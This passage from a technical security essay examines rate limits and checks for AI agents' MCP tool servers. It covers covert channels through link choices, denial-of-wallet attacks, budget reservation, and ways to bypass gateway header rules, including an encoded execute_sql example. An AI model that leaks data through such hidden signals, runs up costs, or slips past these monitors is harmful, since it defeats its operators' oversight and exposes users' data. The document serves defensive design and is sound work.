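Separate limits on each type of action leave an attacker with a small amount of each. If the owner instead combined everything into one score and limited that, an attacker could skip the harmless actions and use the whole allowance on the most damaging one.

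In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues separately limit the number of tool calls, the size of each result and the time each call may take, because a tool call by itself may use none of their text budget. In their tests, one task could make at most 400 tool calls, each lasting no more than 120 seconds.

### Signals hidden in ordinary calls

Limits on bytes also miss information that an attacker can infer from the pattern of calls. Suppose the hostile web-fetching server returns a page with four links, about shipping, retail, insurance and farming. The assistant follows the insurance link because the salesperson is working with a customer in that industry. The request contains no customer data, but the attacker can infer from it that the customer is probably in insurance.

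A choice among k links carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice among four carries at most two bits. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies the same principle to messages in general, limiting the leak from each to roughly log₂ of the number of outputs the sender can choose from.

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such signals work when the attacker runs a website that the agent visits. With four possible answers, the attack recovered the right one in 93.8% of the trials where the agent followed a link. Request counts gave 73.5% accuracy and request timing gave 58.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

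The researchers then worked out what users had asked through a series of narrowing choices. Their reconstructions scored 0.89 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when an answer contains wrong concepts or misses right ones. The researchers needed an average of 6.5 probes per question, few enough to stay under every limit discussed so far. Four existing defences, including the information-flow system FIDES, changed the score by less than 0.03 because the requests carried no private text.

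Stealing a key this way would be harder. Each choice among four links carries two bits, so a 32-byte key would take 128 choices, or about 13 minutes at ten calls a minute. At the 3.6% bit error rate that Liang and colleagues measured, about nine of the 256 bits would arrive wrong, and the attacker would need extra calls to correct them. The attacker would also have to get the model to encode the key in its choices, whereas the agents in the experiment simply followed the links most relevant to their task.

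The proposed defence fetches a fixed number of pages, chosen without regard to the user's private information, and lets the model select from the saved copies. This cut the score to 0.39. It also fetches pages that nobody needs, so a tight limit on the web-fetching server would interfere with it.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a separate limit on hidden information. A program estimates how many bits each outgoing message could conceal and deducts them from a token bucket for that destination. For example, base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, can carry six bits per character. A 32-byte key takes 44 characters in base64, which the program would count as up to 264 bits. If the bucket holds 100 bits, the program delays or blocks the message. Stealing the key then takes several calls instead of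 one, provided that the program recognises the encoding.

Adding random delays to messages makes a timing signal less reliable but leaves some of it intact. Releasing messages at fixed intervals removes the signal, because the attacker can no longer affect the gaps between them. Metere reports that the system eliminated every hidden signal tested except one carried by the brightness of images, which it could only restrict. Metere works for the company behind the system and wrote the fifteen encoding methods used to test it, so an outside attacker might find others. No system can remove every signal, since the agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent.

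### Running up the victim's bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, a hostile server wastes the victim's money by getting the agent to keep working. *Persistent Billable State* shows how the charges can grow much faster than the number of calls.

Model providers usually charge by the text token, which is a word or part of a word and is unrelated to the tokens in a rate limiter's bucket. Each time the model decides what to do next, the host normally sends it the conversation so far, including earlier tool results, so the victim pays for the same result repeatedly.

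Suppose the opening prompt contains P text tokens and every tool call adds A more. The second model call processes P + A, the third P + 2A, and so on. After N model calls, the total input is

NP + A × N(N − 1)/2.

If the input starts at 1,000 text tokens and grows by 1,000 with each model call, ten calls process 55,000 tokens in total, 20 process 210,000, and 40 process 820,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the total. The attacker only has to return plausible results that lead the model to make another call, such as a long page of partial matches with a suggestion to try the next page. The extra text also fills the context window.

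The researchers tested the attack in 243 runs with six model families. In the worst case, the model processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call contained. That ratio is so large partly because the attacks began with a request of only a few words, so the dollar costs are easier to interpret. The most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session, and 51 of 69 priced attacks cost more than $0.10. These sums are small for one conversation, but an attacker who controls a popular server could reach thousands of conversations.

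Much of the attack's cost comes from the extra turns and tool calls. In a separate comparison with ordinary tasks that also took four turns and four tool calls, the basic attack cost only 1.25 to 1.31 times as much. Keeping full tool results instead of short summaries raised the average cost by 21% to 30%, depending on the provider. Deleting old results cost even less than summarizing them, but only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on those results succeeded with each provider. With summaries, 10 succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other.

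The proposed defence includes an alarm on growth. Let pₜ be the number of text tokens in the prompt at turn t, and let Δpₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. The alarm stops the session if

Δpₜ > L, or if Δpₜ/p₁ > q and Δpₜ > 2,000.

The first condition detects a very large result, and the second a result that is large compared with the opening prompt. The floor of 2,000 prevents false alarms in conversations that start with a few words. With the moderate settings, L is 10,000 and q is 3. If the opening prompt has 1,500 text tokens, a tool result that adds 5,000 stops the session, while one that adds 4,000 does not.

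An attacker who knows the rule can add 9,999 text tokens every turn to a conversation with a long enough opening prompt. The defence therefore also sets fixed budgets:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Text tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth per turn, L | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth relative to the opening prompt, q | 2 | 3 | 10 |
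| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

All three presets stopped all 41 recorded attacks. A recorded attacker can't adapt, so the tests also included seven constructed sequences, most of them designed to stay below particular thresholds. The moderate preset stopped all seven, at a cost of no more than $0.105 each. The growth alarm interrupted only 2 of 1,050 ordinary runs.

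The moderate fixed cap of five consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed eight to twelve steps. Applying the cap only when the prompt was also growing suspiciously removed those interruptions, though the $0.10 cost limit still stopped seven tasks.

The researchers then tried releasing more money, up to $0.16, when the host had verified progress. This method completed 22 of 24 test tasks, while a fixed $0.10 limit completed 13. The real advantage is probably smaller, since the fixed limit completed 9 of 12 tasks when it ran second but only 4 of 12 when it ran first, perhaps because the provider charged less for text it had already stored.

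Even a perfect session limit leaves two gaps. An attacker who can start 1,000 sessions can spend up to the limit in each, so the account also needs a daily cap. And if a malicious tool steals the company's API key for a model, the attacker can spend money without going through the host, and only a limit at the provider would restrict that spending. *MalTool* (2026) includes this kind of theft in its catalogue of malicious tool behaviour.

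### Reserving the cost before each call

A cost limit that checks the bill after each call can notice an overspend only once it has happened. That is how one constructed attack reached $0.105 under a $0.10 limit. *Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by setting aside the money, or in its case the text tokens, in advance:

1. The gateway adds the size of the request to the longest answer the model is allowed to give, and reserves that amount. If the remaining budget is too small, it refuses the request.
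2. It records the reservation and sends the request.
3. When the answer arrives, it charges the actual amount and returns the rest to the budget.
4. It checks the result before passing it to the agent.

Suppose a task has 20,000 text tokens left. The next request contains 8,000 and the answer may contain up to 16,000, so the gateway would have to reserve 24,000 and refuses the request. The answer could have used only 1,000, and then the request would have fit within the budget. But reserving the maximum ensures that the total never exceeds the budget, as long as the provider enforces the maximum answer length and nobody can bypass the gateway.

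The same records help with irreversible actions. If the connection fails after the gateway has sent a payment, the reservation stays in place until the gateway confirms whether the payment went through. The system does not allow the agent to retry before then, because a retry might pay the supplier twice.

Chen and colleagues tested three attacks on agents that handled tasks such as airline bookings and customer support. The table shows the results for one model, Qwen3.8-Flash, with each attack at its highest intensity.

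| Attack | Text tokens per task without the defence | With the defence | Tasks completed without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding added after up to four tool calls | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% | 43% |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% | 48% |

The defence reduced consumption by 77% against a single huge result, but by only 5% against false errors. When there was no attack, the system completed 76% of tasks with or without the defence, and used almost the same amount of text.

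The first row shows that under a strict budget, the attacker wasted less money but stopped more of the work. The system keeps 10% of the total budget for at most three attempts to resume a task interrupted by an exhausted budget or a detected loop. With this reserve, it completed 55% to 64% of tasks under the three attacks, averaged over all intensities, compared with 21% to 31% when it simply halted at each interruption.

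The sales office could not easily copy this design, because the host needs a fixed plan for each kind of task and a reliable way to check that each step is complete. The design suits an airline's refund desk better than an assistant that answers whatever the salesperson types.

### What a delay is worth

Defenders of rate limits can concede most of this and still argue that slowing an attack is worthwhile. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, takes this view of hidden signals. It accepts that they can't be eliminated and aims to reduce them to a low rate that people can calculate and monitor.

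The argument for rate limits is strongest when the stolen information loses its value before the attacker can send all of it. If hidden signals can carry one bit a minute, a 256-bit key takes more than four hours to send. If the company replaces the key every hour, the attacker gets at most about 60 bits of each key, and those bits are useless against the next one. This defence works even if nobody detects the attack. It fails if the attacker can send the whole key in one ordinary message, so the company has to close that route first.

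A customer list stays valuable for years, and a company can't replace it, so delay helps by giving people time to stop the theft. In the 17-hour theft, an employee who notices the extra searches after two hours and stops them saves 88,000 of the 100,000 records. The company gets this benefit only if somebody checks the log or an alarm disconnects the server automatically.

A longer attack can also fail without anyone stopping it. If the model carries out each of 2,000 malicious searches with 99.9% reliability, and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all of them is about 14%. The real protection is weaker, because an attacker can often resume after a failure and a partial customer list is still worth stealing. But the drop from 238 successful runs to 185 in the Silent Egress experiment suggests that extra steps reduce success even when an attack has only four. An owner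 can make an attack take more steps by having the tools return less per call, which also gives the model and the staff more chances to interrupt it.

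## Where limits and checks should be enforced

When the company with 20 servers limits database searches to ten a minute, it has to decide which program counts them. The counter could run in the database server, in a gateway between the hosts and the servers, or in each employee's host. The choice also depends on the protocol, because a program can check only what the messages contain.

| Place | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
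|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every call it receives and every result it returns | Excess calls, bad arguments, oversized results | Other servers' calls, the conversation behind a call |
| Gateway | Calls from many hosts to many servers | Calls that exceed a shared limit or break a company rule | Most of the conversation, any server that hosts reach directly |
| Host | One user's whole conversation and every server connected to it | A call before it leaves, a result before the model reads it | Other users' calls |
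| Protocol | Nothing, since it only defines the messages | Nothing by itself, though it can require programs to reject certain messages | Anything the messages have no field for, such as who wrote a piece of text |

A limit that protects one data source works best in the server or directly in front of it, because every caller has to pass through that point. A limit on the total across servers needs a gateway, and only the host can check what prompted a call.

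### A four-question test

Krakauer and Schaad propose a way to decide where a control belongs and how far to trust it. They use three tiers. The server tier holds the controls that a server's developer can write, and the gateway tier holds those that need a view of several servers. The protocol tier is for problems that nobody can fix in either place without changing MCP itself. For each control, they ask up to four questions:

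1. Can a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code, prove that the control works? If not, skip to question 3.
2. Can an attacker get around the control without exploiting a bug? If not, confidence is high.
3. Does the control work predictably on threats that pass through the server but fail on threats from outside it? If so, confidence is medium.
4. Can an attacker defeat the control with new wording, an encoding or the model's unpredictability? If so, confidence is low.

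Confidence is high for rejecting expired login tokens. It is medium for a server's log, because the log reliably records the server's own calls but can't show an attack that moves across several servers. It is low for filtering injected instructions out of tool results, because the attacker can keep rephrasing them.

Krakauer and Schaad applied the questions to a list of ten MCP risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security flaws. They assigned five risks to the server tier, three with high confidence and two with medium. Two went to the gateway tier with medium confidence. The other three, including poisoned tool descriptions, went to the protocol tier with low confidence.

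The evidence for these ratings is thin because it comes from the same participant-observer case study as the failed tagging attempt, and Krakauer and Schaad ran no controlled experiments. The tagging failure fits their low rating for server-side defences against injected text. But the file-transfer platform had no gateway controls for MCP and left them to its customers, so the case provides no evidence of how well a gateway performs. Krakauer and Schaad also say that different people applying the questions will reach the same answers, but they don't report testing this with several people.

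### Filling the context window

Krakauer and Schaad used denial of service to test whether their questions work on a new problem, because the OWASP list has no entry for it. They considered tool descriptions and results with so much text that they fill the context window. The extra text costs money, and the host may have to drop older text, possibly including the user's instructions, to make room.

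Suppose the model's context window holds 200,000 tokens and each of the company's 20 servers limits its results to 15,000 tokens. If the model calls every server once, the results can total 300,000 tokens and overflow the window, even though no server exceeds its own limit.

| Control | Tier | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate limit in the server | Server | High | A test can show that it refuses excess calls |
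| Monitoring total use across servers | Gateway | Medium | A server can limit its own output but can't see what other servers add |
| A budget for context space | Protocol | Low | MCP gives a server no way to ask how much space is left |

We can be highly confident that the limiter will refuse the eleventh call, but ten large results may be enough to cause the flood. Krakauer and Schaad therefore also list limits on response size and running time among the server's controls.

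The high rating also depends on how the server runs. If each new connection starts a separate counter, an attacker can get around the limit without exploiting a bug. That changes the answer to the second question, so the rating should fall to medium.

The low rating for a context budget seems too pessimistic for anyone who controls the host. Krakauer and Schaad left host defences out of their study, but a host can count the text tokens in each result before the model reads it and cut off anything beyond, say, 8,000 per server. A unit test can prove that this works, and every result has to pass through the host, so by their own questions the budget should be rated high confidence. It would sometimes cut off text needed for the task, and it wouldn't stop a malicious instruction short enough to fit within it.

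### One rule in the routing headers

The July 2026 revision made it much easier for gateways to count calls. In Körbächer's example, a security team wants to allow at most 10 execute_sql calls per tenant per minute. The execute_sql tool runs a database query, and a tenant is one of several customers that share a service.

Previously, the gateway had to parse the whole JSON body of each request to find the tool's name. Körbächer writes that platform teams usually refused to build rules that relied on this parsing because it took a lot of computation and broke easily. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) now requires clients to copy some of this information into HTTP headers, the labelled lines before the body.

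| Header | Example | What the client copies into it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP-Protocol-Version | 2026-07-28 | The protocol version |
| Mcp-Method | tools/call | The type of request |
| Mcp-Name | execute_sql | The tool's name |
| Mcp-Param-Region | us-west1 | An argument that the server has chosen to publish |

For each request, the gateway identifies the tenant and reads the method and tool name. If the request calls execute_sql, the gateway adds one to that tenant's count, and it refuses the call if the tenant has already made ten in the past minute.

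The gateway should identify the tenant from the request's verified access token. A server could instead publish the tenant as an argument, which Körbächer lists as an option, but the model fills in the arguments, so an injected instruction could make it name a different tenant in each call. Each name would have its own allowance of ten. Checking the headers would not reveal the problem, because they would match the body every time.

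The rule also counts queries regardless of what they return. The specification's example of an execute_sql call contains the query "SELECT * FROM users", which returns every row in the table. A gateway that reads only headers would count that as one call out of ten. To limit how many records are returned, the company needs a control in the server or a gateway that reads the results.

### Three ways around the rule

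Injected text can influence the model's choice of tool and arguments, but a client that follows the specification will still copy the tool's name into the header correctly. The failures below therefore mostly help someone who has stolen an access token and writes the requests directly. Outdated clients can also bypass the rule by accident.

An attacker can use an older protocol version to send a request with the header "Mcp-Name: get_weather" and a body that calls execute_sql. The November 2025 version doesn't define this header, so a server following it would ignore the header and run the query. Many servers may accept both old and new protocol versions. According to the documentation for version 2 of Model Context Protocol's official TypeScript SDK, then in beta, the SDK serves both by default. pgEdge describes an MCP server for Postgres that treats a request with no sign of the new version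 as an old one.

The gateway should reject any request whose version header is missing or older than July 2026, as the Model Context Protocol recommends. If the company can't refuse older requests yet, Körbächer suggests sending them to a separate path that reads the request body.

This check has to cover every route. Körbächer's sample configuration applies it only to requests with a European region in the header and sends all other requests to a default server without checking the version. An old client that leaves out the region header would therefore skip the check. Körbächer says the version check is only illustrative, but a team that copies the sample unchanged would have this gap.

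A request that uses the current version can also have a header that doesn't match its body. For example, the gateway reads "get_weather" in the header and lets the call through, but the server finds "execute_sql" in the body. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports Akamai's warning that such mismatches can bypass security controls.

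The specification requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject a mismatch with HTTP status 400 and error code -32020. The gateway's rule is therefore reliable only if the server's developer implemented that comparison correctly. Before relying on the rule, the company can send each server a deliberately mismatched request and confirm that the server rejects it. An alarm for these errors should trigger on -32020, because Körbächer found that some documentation still shows an earlier code.

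The third failure comes from encoding. HTTP headers can safely carry only a limited set of characters, so clients must write other values in Base64 between two markers. A region called São Paulo would arrive encoded, and a rule that looks for the plain name would miss it. An attacker could also encode a name that doesn't need it and send execute_sql as:

`=?base64?ZXhlY3V0ZV9zcWw=?=`

The server decodes this, finds that it matches the body and runs the query. The header rules don't appear to require servers to reject unnecessary encoding, so the gateway has to decode every marked value before comparing it with a rule.

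Rules also need to handle missing values. If a call doesn't specify a region, the client leaves out the region header. A rule that blocks a named region would let this call through, and the server might then use that region by default.

### What a gateway puts at risk

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends using gateways to centralize functions such as logging, so that developers don't have to build these functions into every component. But a gateway that handles everyone's calls is an attractive target. HTTPS encrypts headers along with the body, so the gateway has to decrypt each request to apply even a simple header rule, and it can then read the request's access token. An attacker who takes over the gateway may be able to collect tokens for every user and every server behind it. If the gateway logs in to the servers itself, it holds those credentials as well.

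The coalition recommends short-lived tokens that work only with a key held by the client. That would make copied tokens much less useful elsewhere, although an attacker inside the gateway could still alter requests passing through it. The company could also run separate gateways for sensitive servers such as payroll, but then no single gateway would handle all the calls.

A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, when nobody can use any of the 20 servers through it. A mistake in one of its rules can also block everyone. The company can reduce outages by running several copies of the gateway, but the copies then have to share their counts. The company also has to decide in advance whether they refuse calls when the shared count is unavailable.

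Körbächer suggests that the gateway save time by caching the result of each token check instead of repeating the check for every request. If it caches results for 60 seconds, a token that the company has just cancelled can keep working for up to a minute. At ten searches a minute and 50 records per search, another 500 records could leave in that minute. An emergency cut-off should therefore also clear the cached results.

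A gateway can't monitor servers that don't connect through it. These include local stdio servers, whose messages have no HTTP headers and never cross the network. According to the coalition, running servers locally gives up central security controls in exchange for simplicity and direct access to local tools. It considers local servers appropriate for development and personal use but warns that they may be inadequate for sensitive data or many users.

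If the company wants the ten-search limit to cover everyone, it should run the database server remotely behind the gateway. It should also configure the database to accept connections only from that server, so nobody can bypass the limit with the database password.

### What the host has to do

The host has access to calls to both local and remote servers, the user's request, and all the text the model read before making a call. It should therefore check whether an untrusted page prompted the model to send an email. The host should also keep part of the log, because the coalition wants logs to record which prompt led to each tool call, and servers don't receive those prompts.

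A limit in the host covers only that host's user, though, so the allowances of separate hosts add up, as separate counters do. It can stop a runaway assistant from annoying its user, but it can't replace a limit at the database.

Users may also change their host's settings. The coalition suggests that organisations use hosts with settings that ordinary users can't change, and with confirmation prompts turned on. It also suggests letting the server request confirmation before a dangerous action. Under the July revision, the server replies to the call with a request for input, and the client sends the call again with the user's answer. This helps when a host has no prompts of its own, but the host still has to display the question, and the server can't verify whether a person read it or the host answered automatically.

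### What the specification requires

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says servers must limit the rate of tool calls, as well as validate inputs, control access and sanitise outputs. It doesn't specify how many calls to allow, over what period, or whose calls to count together, so a server could arguably comply by setting a very high limit that restarts with each new connection.

The page's requirements for clients are weaker. Clients "should" ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them the inputs before a call. In specifications like this one, "should", unlike "must", allows exceptions for a good reason, so a host that never asks for confirmation can still claim to follow the protocol.

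The current MCP specification contains several normative security requirements, although *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft published a month before the July revision, states that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". The draft's claim is close to the truth for rate limits, because nobody can test compliance without knowing what the limit should be. The rule on mismatched headers is much easier to test, because a tester can check whether the server returns the required error.

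Rate limits should differ between servers, because a limit that is safe for weather reports would be too high for payments. The specification could require each server to publish its limit and whether it applies to each connection, each user or the whole service. Hosts and gateways could then compare the published limit with their own, although a hostile server could publish a false limit.

The coalition approved its guidance in January 2026 for earlier versions of the protocol. The guidance lists missing rate limits as one of twelve threat categories. Its table of controls includes payload limits on every transport, which would help against oversized results, but no limits on the number of calls.

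The coalition's advice on sandboxing is firmer. Servers that read files, run commands, open network connections or execute code written by a model should always run in a sandbox. The coalition warns against relying on an ordinary container as a strong boundary and suggests adding more isolation, such as Kata Containers, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines.

The coalition can't require anyone to follow this advice. The official SDKs leave sandboxing to whoever deploys the server, much as Anthropic did with launch commands in the OX Security dispute. The transport rules recommend that local HTTP servers accept connections only from the same machine, but this doesn't restrict what a server can do once it is running.

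Before connecting a new server, the company should ask its developer what the actual rate limit is, whose calls count towards it, and whether a restart resets the count. It should then test the answers by exceeding the limit over several connections.
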